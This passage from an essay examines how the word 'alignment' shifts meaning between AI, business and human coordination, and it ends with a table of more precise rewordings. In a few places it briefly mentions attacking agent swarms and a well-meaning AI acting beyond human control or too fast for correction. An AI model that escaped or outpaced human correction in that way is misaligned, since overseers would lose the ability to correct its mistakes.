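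An engineer in Beijing could spend the morning aligning a model with its users and the afternoon aligning with her manager about the deadline. She is unlikely to confuse the two meanings of "align", because it is clear from context whether the word refers to a model or a manager.

### When context is enough

People who defend the broad use of "alignment" can point to this engineer. They can also point to Amodei, who used "misalignment" for a swarm of attacking agents in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described Anthropic's business decisions as "aligned with our mission". Readers understand without a definition that the second phrase isn't about training AI. Most words have several meanings, and people can usually tell which one is intended.

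A shared word can also help people find ideas in other fields. The comparison with incomplete contracts gave AI researchers a way to think about gaps in rewards, and requirements engineers have useful experience with hidden assumptions. Someone who heard that AI researchers and requirements engineers both worked on "alignment" might look for the connection. The word may have helped little, though, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explained exactly which part of a contract corresponded to which part of a reward, and that explanation would have been just as useful under another name.

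Context helps least when people and AI systems appear in the same sentence. "The agents were misaligned" could mean that they failed to share information or that they had bad goals. "The labs need alignment" could mean that they need an agreement or better-behaved models. OpenAI's post on limits contains a more difficult case. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports the post's warning that even if people built "perfectly aligned AI", something far beyond their understanding might also be beyond their control. This is close to a contradiction if "perfectly aligned" includes accepting correction, but it makes sense if the phrase means having good values, because a well-meaning system might act before anyone understood what it was doing.

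It seems reasonable to keep "alignment" for the name of a field and for sentences where the context leaves no doubt. In a law, a contract or a safety claim, writers can avoid most of the trouble by naming who or what should match what, and how anyone would know:

| Ambiguous sentence | Possible rewording |
|---|---|
| "Our model is aligned." | "In 300 tests, outside evaluators found no answers that broke our published rules." |
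| "We need international alignment on AI." | "The EU and the United States should require the same safety tests." |
| "Our AI strategy is aligned." | "Each of our AI projects supports a goal in the business plan." |
| "The agents were misaligned." | "The flight agent did not tell the hotel agent when the traveller would arrive." |
| "The labs are misaligned." | "Each lab would slow down if the others did, but none can check whether they have." |
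| "We will assist any value-aligned project." | "We will assist any project whose board has adopted these five commitments." |
| "AI must be aligned with society." | "Parliament should decide when police may use the system, and the developer should show that it refuses all other uses." |
| "Even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control." | "Even an AI that wants what we want may act too quickly for us to correct its mistakes." |
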